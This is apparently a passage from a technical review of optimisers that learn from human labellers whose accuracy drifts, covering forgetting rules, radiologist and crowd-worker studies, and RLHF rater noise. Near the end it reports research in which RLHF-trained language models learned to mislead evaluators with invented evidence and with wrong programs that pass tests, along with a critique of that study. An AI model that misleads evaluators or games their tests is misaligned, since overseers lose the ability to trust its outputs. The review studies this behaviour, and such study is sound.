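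COBOL's settings give a similar result. COBOL skips the query when the interval for the chemist's belief at a mixture is narrower than 0.1. Suppose the chemist has judged one mixture n times and rejected it about half the time. The log-likelihood is then about nδ²/8 lower at a distance δ from the best fit. Xu and colleagues initially allow a drop of 0.01, so the interval extends √(0.08/n) on either side of the best fit. Its width falls to 0.1 after 32 labels. With five labels the width is about 0.25, so the optimiser would still have to query the chemist.

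The handover guarantee, which limits the number of label queries, relies on these intervals narrowing as labels accumulate. A fixed window limits how narrow they can get. If they stay wider than the threshold, the proof no longer rules out the number of queries growing in proportion to the length of the search. COBOL would still skip the query whenever the guided candidate fails a check, and the no-harm guarantee still holds because it doesn't depend on the labels.

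The number of queries per step can approach zero only if the optimiser keeps labels for longer and longer. In the toy model, labels that last L steps need 25/L queries per step. Similarly, the regret bound that Zhou and Shroff prove for sliding windows has a term proportional to T/√w, so with a fixed window w the bound grows in proportion to the number of rounds T. A lengthening window would suit a novice whose accuracy levels off, but not a chemist who gets tired every afternoon.

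### Forgetting only after a change

An optimiser could avoid most of these questions by forgetting only when the labeller has changed. *Event-Triggered Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization* proposes such an algorithm for measurements of a changing function. The algorithm treats the function as fixed until the data conflict with the model's error bounds, then resets its data set. The designer does not need to know the rate of change in advance.

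In the toy model, one sudden change in 1,000 steps would then require 25 additional labels, or 50 in all, instead of 250. However, the algorithm can detect changes because it receives a measurement in every round. An optimiser that has stopped asking the chemist cannot detect when the chemist's accuracy changes, so it would need to ask occasional check questions. One every 20 steps would add 50 labels, for a total of about 100.

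Check questions work best for large, sudden changes. A slow decline may stay within the error bounds for a long time, and until it crosses them the optimiser keeps using outdated labels. Detection also depends on the model's settings. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* points out that fitting a time-invariant model to changing data requires careful assumptions about the noise and how quickly the function varies from point to point. If the assumed noise is too high, the model will treat a real change as noise.

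### Eight times the questions for half the error

If the chemist changes steadily, the designer can choose how long to keep labels and how often to ask. Take the estimate of a single probability near one half, which moves by Δ per step. If the optimiser asks q questions per step and keeps each label for L steps, it has qL labels at any time, and the total error is about

ε = 0.5/√(qL) + ΔL/2

These are the same statistical and drift errors as in the earlier calculation of the best window, except that the optimiser no longer asks in every step. For a given error ε, the number of questions is smallest when a third of the error comes from drift:

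L = 2ε/(3Δ) and q = 27Δ/(32ε³)

The table uses Δ = 0.0001, which moves the probability by 10 percentage points in 1,000 steps.

| Total error | Without drift, labels needed in all | With drift, labels needed per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25 | 84 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 675 |

Halving the error takes four times as many labels without drift and eight times as many with it. The chemist answers the questions only once if there is no drift, but otherwise the optimiser has to keep asking. Even if it asks a question in every step, it can't get the error below about 0.044.

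Li and Li (2025), in *Constrained Feedback Learning for Non-Stationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, find the same ratio in a harder problem. A learner chooses among K options in each of T rounds, but can check the payoff of its choice only B times. If the average payoffs never change, the best achievable regret is of order

√K·T/√B

If they change by a total of V, it is of order

(K·V)^(1/3)·T/B^(1/3)

ignoring logarithmic factors. With T = 10,000, K = 10 and V = 1, and without constants, 1,250 checks give a regret of about 2,000. Reducing this to 1,000 takes a check in every one of the 10,000 rounds. If the payoffs never changed, 1,250 checks would give a regret of about 890, and 5,000 would be enough to halve it.

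Li and Li's algorithm achieves this rate without needing V as an input. It runs copies of a standard learning method over periods of many different lengths, so that short runs catch sudden changes and long ones catch gradual changes. Each run checks payoffs at the start and then repeats the same mix of options without checking. For example, if a run chose an option in 20 of 50 checked rounds, it chooses that option 40% of the time afterwards. The algorithm reserves about half of its checks for these opening batches and makes more checks when its total falls behind a steady pace. If it saved all its checks for later, a change could go unnoticed for a long time.

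The payoffs in this model are correct apart from noise, and only the options change. A chemist with a mistaken theory would be a worse source, because asking the chemist more questions would not correct the theory.

### Replacing old measurements with fresh ones

Extra observations can make average regret shrink to zero even when the function keeps changing. In *Time-varying Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization with Experts* (2025), Mauduit, Berthier and Simonetto find that for very smooth functions of d variables, the number needed at step t is of order (ln t)^d.

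Their model of change, called uncertainty injection, again treats measurements as noisier the older they are. At step T, a measurement from step t has the variance

σ²·((T − t)² + 1)

A measurement that is one step old has twice the variance of a fresh one, so it carries half the weight. A measurement ten steps old carries 1/101 of the weight. The weights add up to only 1 + 1/2 + 1/5 + 1/10 + …, or about 2.1, so however long an optimiser had been measuring a single mixture, its estimate of the present value would be only about as precise as one from two fresh measurements.

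The algorithm, SparQ-GP-UCB, replaces most of the old data in every step:

1. It measures the point it has just chosen.
2. It discards every measurement whose variance has grown above σ²·ln t. At step 10,000 this leaves only the last three.
3. It selects a small set of past points at random, favouring sets whose points are far apart, because neighbouring points give much the same information.
4. It obtains fresh values at those points from an outside source, which Mauduit and colleagues call the expert.
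5. It refits the surrogate model and chooses the next point by the usual rule.

The third step uses only the locations of the points, so the algorithm can decide which values to request before it sees them. A few fresh values are enough because a very smooth function cannot vary much between well-spread points. The regret is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, the same as for a function that never changes.

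This guarantee requires a limit on how much the function can change in one step, and fresh values that are correct on average. It also assumes that the errors in old measurements are independent, which is doubtful because any two old measurements miss all the changes since the later one was taken. Assuming independence can make old data seem much more useful than they are. For example, if a value follows a random walk whose steps have the same variance as the measurement noise, 10,000 measurements are about as informative as 1.6 fresh ones, but the assumption would give a figure of about 9.8. This should matter less for SparQ-GP-UCB, which discards nearly all old data, than for methods that keep them.

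#### How many is logarithmically many?

The chemist's electrolyte has three adjustable quantities, so, ignoring constants, the optimiser would need about (ln 200)³ ≈ 149 fresh values in the 200th round. The method would be useless if each value took a week to measure, but if the chemist could supply one every two minutes, the round would take about five hours.

However, Mauduit and colleagues say that the expert is not meant to be a human. Their examples are network sensors that can be reactivated, simulations that can be rerun, and earlier settings of a learning system that can be tested on new data. A chemist's answers would qualify only if they were correct on average and the theory covered accept-or-reject labels as well as numerical values.

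In the first experiment, the best point of a one-dimensional function moved back and forth over 500 steps. SparQ-GP-UCB was the only method that found and followed it on average across 40 runs, but it received about 37 extra observations per step, while its rivals took only one measurement. The rivals that use windows, restarts or discounts had average regrets of roughly 1.2 to 1.8 per step. Choosing points at random would give about 1.3, so their settings, which followed the recommendations in the original papers, evidently did not suit the problem. The experiment therefore gives little evidence of how much the extra observations would add to a well-tuned window.

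The second experiment used two years of daily ozone readings from 28 sensors around New York City. SparQ-GP-UCB again had the lowest regret. The ordinary optimiser that keeps all its data did about as well as the other forgetting methods, possibly because the place with the most ozone hardly moved. With only 28 sensors, a few dozen fresh readings per day would cover the whole network and make the highest reading easy to find.

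In their later paper, Mauduit and colleagues reduce the number of refreshes. The optimiser obtains fresh values only at the start of each period and relies on its own measurements between refreshes. The periods get longer as the search goes on. For a function that wanders at random, one setting the theory allows gives periods of about ten steps by step 10,000, and about 1,300 refreshes in total instead of 10,000. But to set the length of the periods, the designer needs to know how quickly old measurements go out of date, or at least an upper limit on that rate.

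### The value of forgetting a label

The methods described so far choose which labels to forget by age or by a general model of change. Kapoor and Horvitz (2007), in *On Discarding, Caching, and Recalling Samples in Active Learning*, instead estimate the value of each label separately, on the same scale as the burden of asking a question. They apply this to BusyBody, a program that learns when a computer user would mind an interruption. BusyBody has to interrupt the user to get a label.

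The program keeps a buffer of the latest items, which need no labels, to represent current conditions. It calculates J, the expected cost of its mistakes on those items, and uses J to make three kinds of decision.

- **Asking.** The value of a new label is k·(J − J′)/b − C. Here J′ is the expected cost with the new label, averaged over the two possible answers, b is the number of items in the buffer, k is the number of items still to come, and C is the price of the question.
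- **Forgetting.** The value of forgetting a label is J minus the expected cost without that label. If it is positive, the program moves the label to a cache.
- **Recalling.** The value of recalling a cached label is J minus the expected cost with that label restored. If it is positive, the program starts using the label again.

Suppose a question costs $2 and the answer would save an average of $0.03 on each later item. The program should ask if 100 items are still to come, since the answer is then worth $3, but not if only 50 are, since it is then worth $1.50. Recalling a label costs nothing because the user has already answered the question.

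Kapoor and Horvitz tested the method on simulated data and on two weeks of recorded activity from each of two people. The table compares the full method with a version that decides when to ask but never forgets. Total cost includes mistakes and interruptions.

| Data | Questions, full method | Questions, no forgetting | Total cost, full method | Total cost, no forgetting | Accuracy, full method | Accuracy, no forgetting |
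|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program manager | 35 | 109 | $172 | $316 | 68.3% | 66.2% |
| Software developer | 12 | 39 | $34 | $77 | 85.6% | 89.0% |
| Simulated | 5 | 9 | $8 | $14 | 96.8% | 94.5% |

Forgetting reduced the number of questions to about a third for both people, whereas Xu and colleagues' window increased it. This is probably mainly because BusyBody drops only the labels that currently seem harmful and can restore them without asking again. In the simulated data, the items alternated between two groups every 20 steps, so labels that had become useless soon became useful again. A laboratory that alternates between two families of electrolytes might see a similar benefit.

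Kapoor and Horvitz did not test forgetting without recall, so their results do not show how much each contributes. They also measured each method's accuracy on the items it had not asked about, so the test items differed between methods.

For a labeller whose accuracy changes, the rule has a more serious weakness. The program has no access to the correct answers, so it calculates J from its own predictions. Labels that contradict the majority make those predictions less certain and raise J, whether or not the labels are correct. Suppose the optimiser has ten early "reject" labels and two recent "accept" labels for similar mixtures, and estimates probabilities by counting labels, with one imaginary label of each kind added. The chance of "accept" is then 3/14, so the optimiser predicts "reject" with an estimated error rate of 21%. Removing one recent label would lower that estimate to 15%,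 while removing one early label would raise it to 23%. The rule therefore drops both recent labels, even if they are the correct ones because the chemist has just abandoned a mistaken theory.

An optimiser could avoid this by calculating J on mixtures the laboratory has measured. Early labels that disagreed with the measurements would then look harmful. This requires more laboratory work, but some of the measurements will already exist.

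### A few minutes against a week

Whether the extra questions matter depends on how many resources a label takes compared with an objective evaluation. Xu and colleagues consider the labelling effort negligible for batteries, because a label takes an expert several minutes at most and a prototype cell takes at least a week.

If a window raises the number of label queries from 60 to 200 in a search with 40 week-long tests, the additional 140 labels take the chemist less than five hours at two minutes each, spread over most of a year. Avoiding a single test would save many times that. If an hour of testing is worth as much as an hour of the chemist's time, and a week-long test counts as forty hours, a label is worth requesting when it lowers the expected number of wasted tests by more than 1 in 1,200. For batteries, then, the number of extra questions is a poor reason to reject forgetting.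 A stronger objection to the five-label window is that the optimiser would still have only five labels at a time, even with 200 answers.

Forgetting also causes delays that this calculation leaves out. The optimiser has to wait for each answer, so an automated laboratory that could otherwise run all night may stand idle until the chemist arrives. With COBOL as designed, the experts in the battery tests had no questions to answer after about the middle of the search.

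More questions can also make the labeller less accurate. In Zhang and colleagues' example fatigue curve, accuracy falls to 73% after 60 answers in one session. If the optimiser discarded 60 old labels and asked for all the replacements in one afternoon, the last ones could easily be less accurate than the labels they replaced. Spreading the questions over several days would avoid this, and week-long tests leave plenty of time to do so.

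When evaluations are quick, the comparison reverses. If a computer can test a program in ten seconds and an expert needs two minutes to judge it, each replacement label takes as much time as twelve tests. That is a good reason to keep the old labels, if the optimiser needs an expert at all.

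## How much real labellers change

Whether an optimiser needs to replace its old labels depends on how much the labeller has changed. Most experiments so far don't measure how much real labellers change, because the researchers simulated the change and often made it large. Measurements of real people come mainly from radiologists who read thousands of similar images and from crowd workers who label data online. Neither group is much like a chemist who answers a few hundred questions about electrolytes, but the measurements give a rough idea of how much and how fast people change.

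### Large declines within a day

*Reading Mammograms?* (Diagnostic Imaging, 2020) describes one of the largest measured declines in accuracy. Between 2013 and 2017, 197 radiologists at conference workshops read test sets of mammograms (breast X-rays), each with 20 abnormal and 40 normal cases. A team at the University of Sydney broke down the results by time of day. The table shows specificity, the share of normal cases that the radiologists correctly called normal.

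| Time of day | Specificity |
|---|---|
| 8:00–10:00 | 82.74% |
| 10:00–12:00 | 71.70% |
| 14:00–16:00 | 81.39% |
| 16:00–18:00 | 73.95% |

Fatigue doesn't explain this pattern well. The team ruled it out because the sessions lasted only two hours. Specificity also recovered in the mid-afternoon before falling again. Sensitivity, the share of cancers the radiologists found, did not change significantly. The team suggests that in the late morning the radiologists flagged any image they were unsure about, which would be a change in criterion rather than a loss of skill. The team also seems to have compared different people at different hours, so part of the gap may reflect who attended when.

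Mou and colleagues looked for declines in the accuracy of individual people. They used the records of CIFAR-10H, for which 2,571 crowd workers each classified 200 small photographs in one session. The accuracy of 18 workers fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first 100 photographs and the last 100. Nine of them had passed the data set's attention checks.

Chance alone would produce some declines of this size. If every worker had the average accuracy of 94.9% throughout, the difference between the two halves would have a standard deviation of about 3.1 points, and about one worker in the data set would fall by more than 10 points. Such a fall is more likely for less accurate workers. Someone who is right 85% of the time throughout has about a 2% chance of it, so it would happen to about four out of 200 such workers.

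Chance may therefore explain some of the nine cases, but probably not all. One worker who passed the checks dropped to about 15% accuracy around the 100th to 120th photograph and then recovered, which is far outside normal variation. Other workers classified the same photographs correctly, so harder photographs don't explain the drop. However, Mou and colleagues count only declines. If gains of more than 10 points were equally common, the case for fatigue would be much weaker.

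Fewer than 1% of the workers had a decline this large, so the three accuracy curves Mou and colleagues used to test their deferral system come from unusual workers.

Long shifts seem to reduce accuracy slightly. The review *Fatigue in radiology* describes a study of ten trainee radiologists who worked for more than ten hours at a stretch. The share of their first reports that had major discrepancies with the final ones rose from 1% to 2% in the last two hours. *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs*, which covers 1,006 images, found no significant difference in errors between morning, evening and night shifts.

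### Fewer false alarms after a hundred cases

The best evidence on change within a session comes from routine cancer screening. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analysed mammograms from 1,069,566 women in England. Two experts from a group of 360 independently read each woman's images. The researchers also counted cancers that appeared within three years of screening, so they could identify many that both experts had missed.

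As the experts read up to 200 cases without a break, their false alarms became less common and their sensitivity did not change. They recalled 4.66% of women for further tests at the start of a session, 3.69% at the 100th case and 3.24% at the 200th. Their time per case also fell, from 74 seconds to 55. Easier cases late in the session do not explain the drop in recalls, because in one arm of the trial that supplied the data, the two experts read the same cases in opposite orders and both became less likely to recall women as the session went on.

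Taylor-Phillips and colleagues attribute this mainly to a shift in criterion, because the experts' ability to tell cancers from normal images did not seem to change. Breaks partly reversed the shift. The recall rate started at about 5% after at least eight hours away from reading, and at 4.7% across all sessions that followed a break of 20 minutes or more.

Norwegian data show a similar fall in false alarms, but also a loss of sensitivity. *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) modelled 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists. The last column of the table is the sum of the radiologists' rates of correct positive and correct negative readings.

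| Position in the batch | Sensitivity | Specificity | All readings that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 88.6% | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| 150th | 85.9% | 95.9% | 95.9% |
| 300th | 82.4% | 96.8% | 96.7% |

These radiologists' overall accuracy rose by about two percentage points, but they missed a larger share of the cancers. Cancer is so rare in screening that these misses hardly affect overall accuracy. A chemist who sees few good mixtures might change in the same way, and an optimiser that tracked only the share of correct labels would not detect the problem. When the goal is to find the single best mixture, rejecting a good mixture is a more serious error than accepting a bad one.

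The fall in sensitivity in the Norwegian data is less certain than the fall in false alarms. Backmann and colleagues could count a missed cancer only if the other radiologist had flagged it, and the radiologists were free to change the order of the cases. Backmann and colleagues also cite an earlier re-analysis of six laboratory studies, *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014). In that re-analysis, sensitivity fell and specificity rose over series of 60 to 100 X-rays or scans, but not over series of 27 to 50 mammograms.

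The criterion may also shift the other way over the course of a day. RSNA's *Radiologist Fatigue, Experience Affect Breast Imaging Call Backs* reports a US study in which the odds of recall rose with each hour. In *The "Hungry Judge" Effect on Prostate MRI Reporting*, Becker, Woo and colleagues (2024) found that 26 radiologists gave slightly more suspicious scores later in the day. The increase was 0.005 points per hour on a five-point scale, which is too small to matter for most purposes. A designer therefore can't assume that labels get worse during the day, or even that they change in one direction.

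### Crowd workers over months

Over longer periods, labellers seem to change very little. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) analysed about nine million annotations from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The table covers workers who completed at least 100 tasks. Its last column averages the size of each worker's change, whether up or down.

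| Task | Period | Workers | Accuracy at start | Accuracy at end | Average size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 9 months | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% | 3.3 points |
| Writing questions and answers | 3 months | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% | 3.1 points |
| Checking other workers' answers | 3 months | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% | 3.1 points |

A worker's accuracy on the first five tasks predicted their accuracy on the last tenth of their tasks with an average error of 3.4 points. In a separate experiment with 1,134 workers, Hata and colleagues varied the quality required for acceptance. Workers did not adjust the quality of their work to the threshold, and many of those who fell below it left.

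The study probably makes labellers look somewhat more stable than they are. People who got bored or careless may have left before their 100th task, and everyone could take a break at any time. The study measured accuracy by agreement with a majority of other workers, so it would miss mistakes that most workers came to share. Comparing the start with the end also hides changes in accuracy that happen within a session and reverse overnight.

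These numbers can go into the earlier formula for the best window, which in its general form is

W = (s/Δ)^(2/3)

where Δ is the drift per label and s is the standard deviation of a single right-or-wrong outcome. The median worker who checked answers cast about 9,050 votes. A change of 3.1 points over that many votes gives a Δ of about 0.0000034, and with s = 0.32 the best window is about 2,000 votes. For a CIFAR-10H worker whose accuracy falls by 10 points between the two halves, Δ is about 0.001 and the best window is about 45 labels.

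A short window makes the accuracy estimate worse if the labeller is stable. With a window of 45 votes, the estimated accuracy of the typical Mechanical Turk worker would be off by about 4.8 points, compared with 1.1 points for the best window. A chemist who changed as slowly as these workers would never give enough labels to make forgetting old ones worthwhile.

### How much do labellers improve?

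Evidence that labellers gain skill with practice is weaker. The English experts made fewer false alarms over a session, but mostly because they changed their criterion. The Mechanical Turk workers who checked answers gained less than one point in three months.

Feedback may matter more than practice. *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms* compares 21 radiologists who routinely read mammograms. Those who received feedback had higher specificity (odds ratio 1.37), while years of experience and the number of mammograms read per year made no clear difference. Because the study compares different people, it can't show that feedback caused the difference, but the result fits Xu and colleagues' suggestion that experts learn from the measurements. A chemist who never sees the laboratory's results may have little opportunity to improve, however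 many labels they give.

The simulated labellers in earlier experiments, such as Zhang and colleagues' tiring expert, change much faster than the real people in these studies, apart from a few of the CIFAR-10H workers.

Other simulations attribute changes in accuracy to forgetting. In *ORIS* (Pandey, Zhu and Purohit, 2024), the simulated labeller forgets a category if they have not seen it for a while, so the optimiser can prevent errors by showing all the categories regularly. The idea comes from psychological research on memory, but *ORIS* assumes the rate of forgetting rather than measuring it. If chemists forgot in the same way, long runs of one family of solvents would make their judgements of other families less reliable.

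### Unstable answers without a trend

Many language models are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested how consistent such judgements are in two data sets with ratings from 0 to 100.

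When the same person rated two very similar items, the ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of 683 pairs in the PRISM data set and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms, although some of the PluriHarms pairs differed in meaning. When the items meant the same thing but were worded differently, 17% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

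These measurements show noise and sensitivity to wording, not a change over time. Someone who gives a greeting a random score in March and another in June has not become less accurate, and a sliding window would only leave the optimiser with fewer random scores. The explanations are also less certain than the measurements. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 inconsistent ratings of identical content and attributed 25 to people having no real opinion, based on their own judgement of each case.

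The less consistent people in PluriHarms also rated prompts as less harmful, by 13 points on average, and removing them changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this difference could be a ceiling effect, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. If the difference is real, adding more labels from the same mix of people won't remove it.

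Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that raters under sustained stress, for example after reviewing distressing material, may start to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional validation, which would be real drift. Suppose rested raters choose a validating answer over a more measured one 40% of the time, and strained raters 70% of the time. If strained raters supply 40% of the labels, the pooled figure is 52%, and the reward model learns to favour the validating answer however many labels it receives.

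This is a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions and propose an audit, but report no measurements of raters. They acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation, and that less exists about people who rank a model's answers.

Asking people to check their old labels may not help much. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, secretly swapped some of people's stated preferences between texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. A chemist might similarly accept an old label as their own view even if they would now judge the mixture differently. Repeating the question without showing the old answer seems safer.

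### When the outputs change and the person does not

Evaluators can also become less accurate because the material they judge becomes more misleading. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people judge the outputs of small language models before and after RLHF. In one task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long text. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

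| Task and source of the training reward | Evaluators' errors before RLHF | Evaluators' errors after RLHF | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judgements on the same task | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from general chatbot preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

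The trained models had learned to support wrong answers with more convincing evidence, some of it invented, and to write wrong programs that passed the evaluators' tests. Tiredness and carelessness do not explain the increase in errors. The evaluators did not know which version of the model they were judging. They used the full three minutes on the questions for both versions, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds against 540. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the task, made more errors on the trained model's outputs.

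Later work casts doubt on whether ordinary training would have this effect. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, ICLR Blogposts, 2026) examines the earlier study's code. In the question task, the software had cut the texts so short that in about 86–88% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer. The reward model was not given the text at all, so it could reward only how convincing an argument sounded.

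They reran the version with general chatbot preferences, using full texts, a newer model and a few other changes. The share of correct answers rose from 49% to 72% during training, but had stayed at about 50% in the original. When they cut the texts again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but it no longer got worse as its reward rose. In the LessWrong version of the post, Wen and colleagues reply that such cuts are common in practice, and that they withheld the text from the reward model to imitate human judges with too little time to read it.

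Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and their criticism is about how the misleading outputs were produced. So the evaluators' errors are still good evidence that a person's accuracy can fall by 7 to 16 percentage points even when the person hasn't changed. It is much less clear how often normal training produces such outputs.

### Minutes, months and training rounds

The table converts some of these changes into log-odds weights. The first two rows use specificity in place of overall accuracy.

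| Change | Accuracy | Log-odds weight | Timescale |
|---|---|---|---|
| English experts, from the start of the day to late in a session | 95.3% to 96.5% | 3.0 to 3.3 | One to two hours |
| Radiologists at workshops, early to late morning | 82.7% to 71.7% | 1.6 to 0.9 | Hours |
| Mechanical Turk workers checking answers | 88.1% to 89.0% | 2.0 to 2.1 | Three months |
| Evaluators of programs, before and after RLHF | 68.7% to 54.3% | 0.8 to 0.2 | One round of training |
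| Evaluators of answers, before and after RLHF on the same task | 57.1% to 41.5% | 0.3 to −0.3 | One round of training |

Ordinary changes over hours or months leave the weight positive and often almost the same, which is a reason to keep old labels. The weight changes sign only in the last row. There the newer labels are the misleading ones, so a sliding window would keep them and discard the better, older labels.

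Lapses of attention last minutes, while shifts in criterion build up over an hour or two and partly reverse after a break. These timescales suggest that, to track both, an optimiser should also record timestamps and use them to count the questions since the last break. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, RLHF data sets often include timestamps and sometimes identify the rater, but usually lack information on breaks, workload and earlier material.

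Repeated items would make it possible to tell labellers who change from those who were never consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that most widely used RLHF data sets contain too few repeated items for this, and suggest adding a small set of them.

Items with known answers are the only direct measure of accuracy, but they reveal only large changes in a single labeller. An optimiser needs about 140 such items from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 95% to 85%. It would need over 4,000 to detect a change as small as the one in the English experts. A laboratory could never measure so small a change in a single chemist, but the change would hardly affect the label weights.

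Developers training a language model also need to record which version of the model produced each labelled output. They could then mix some older outputs with known answers into each new batch. If evaluators judge the old outputs as well as before but make more mistakes on the new ones, the extra mistakes come from a change in the model rather than in the evaluators.
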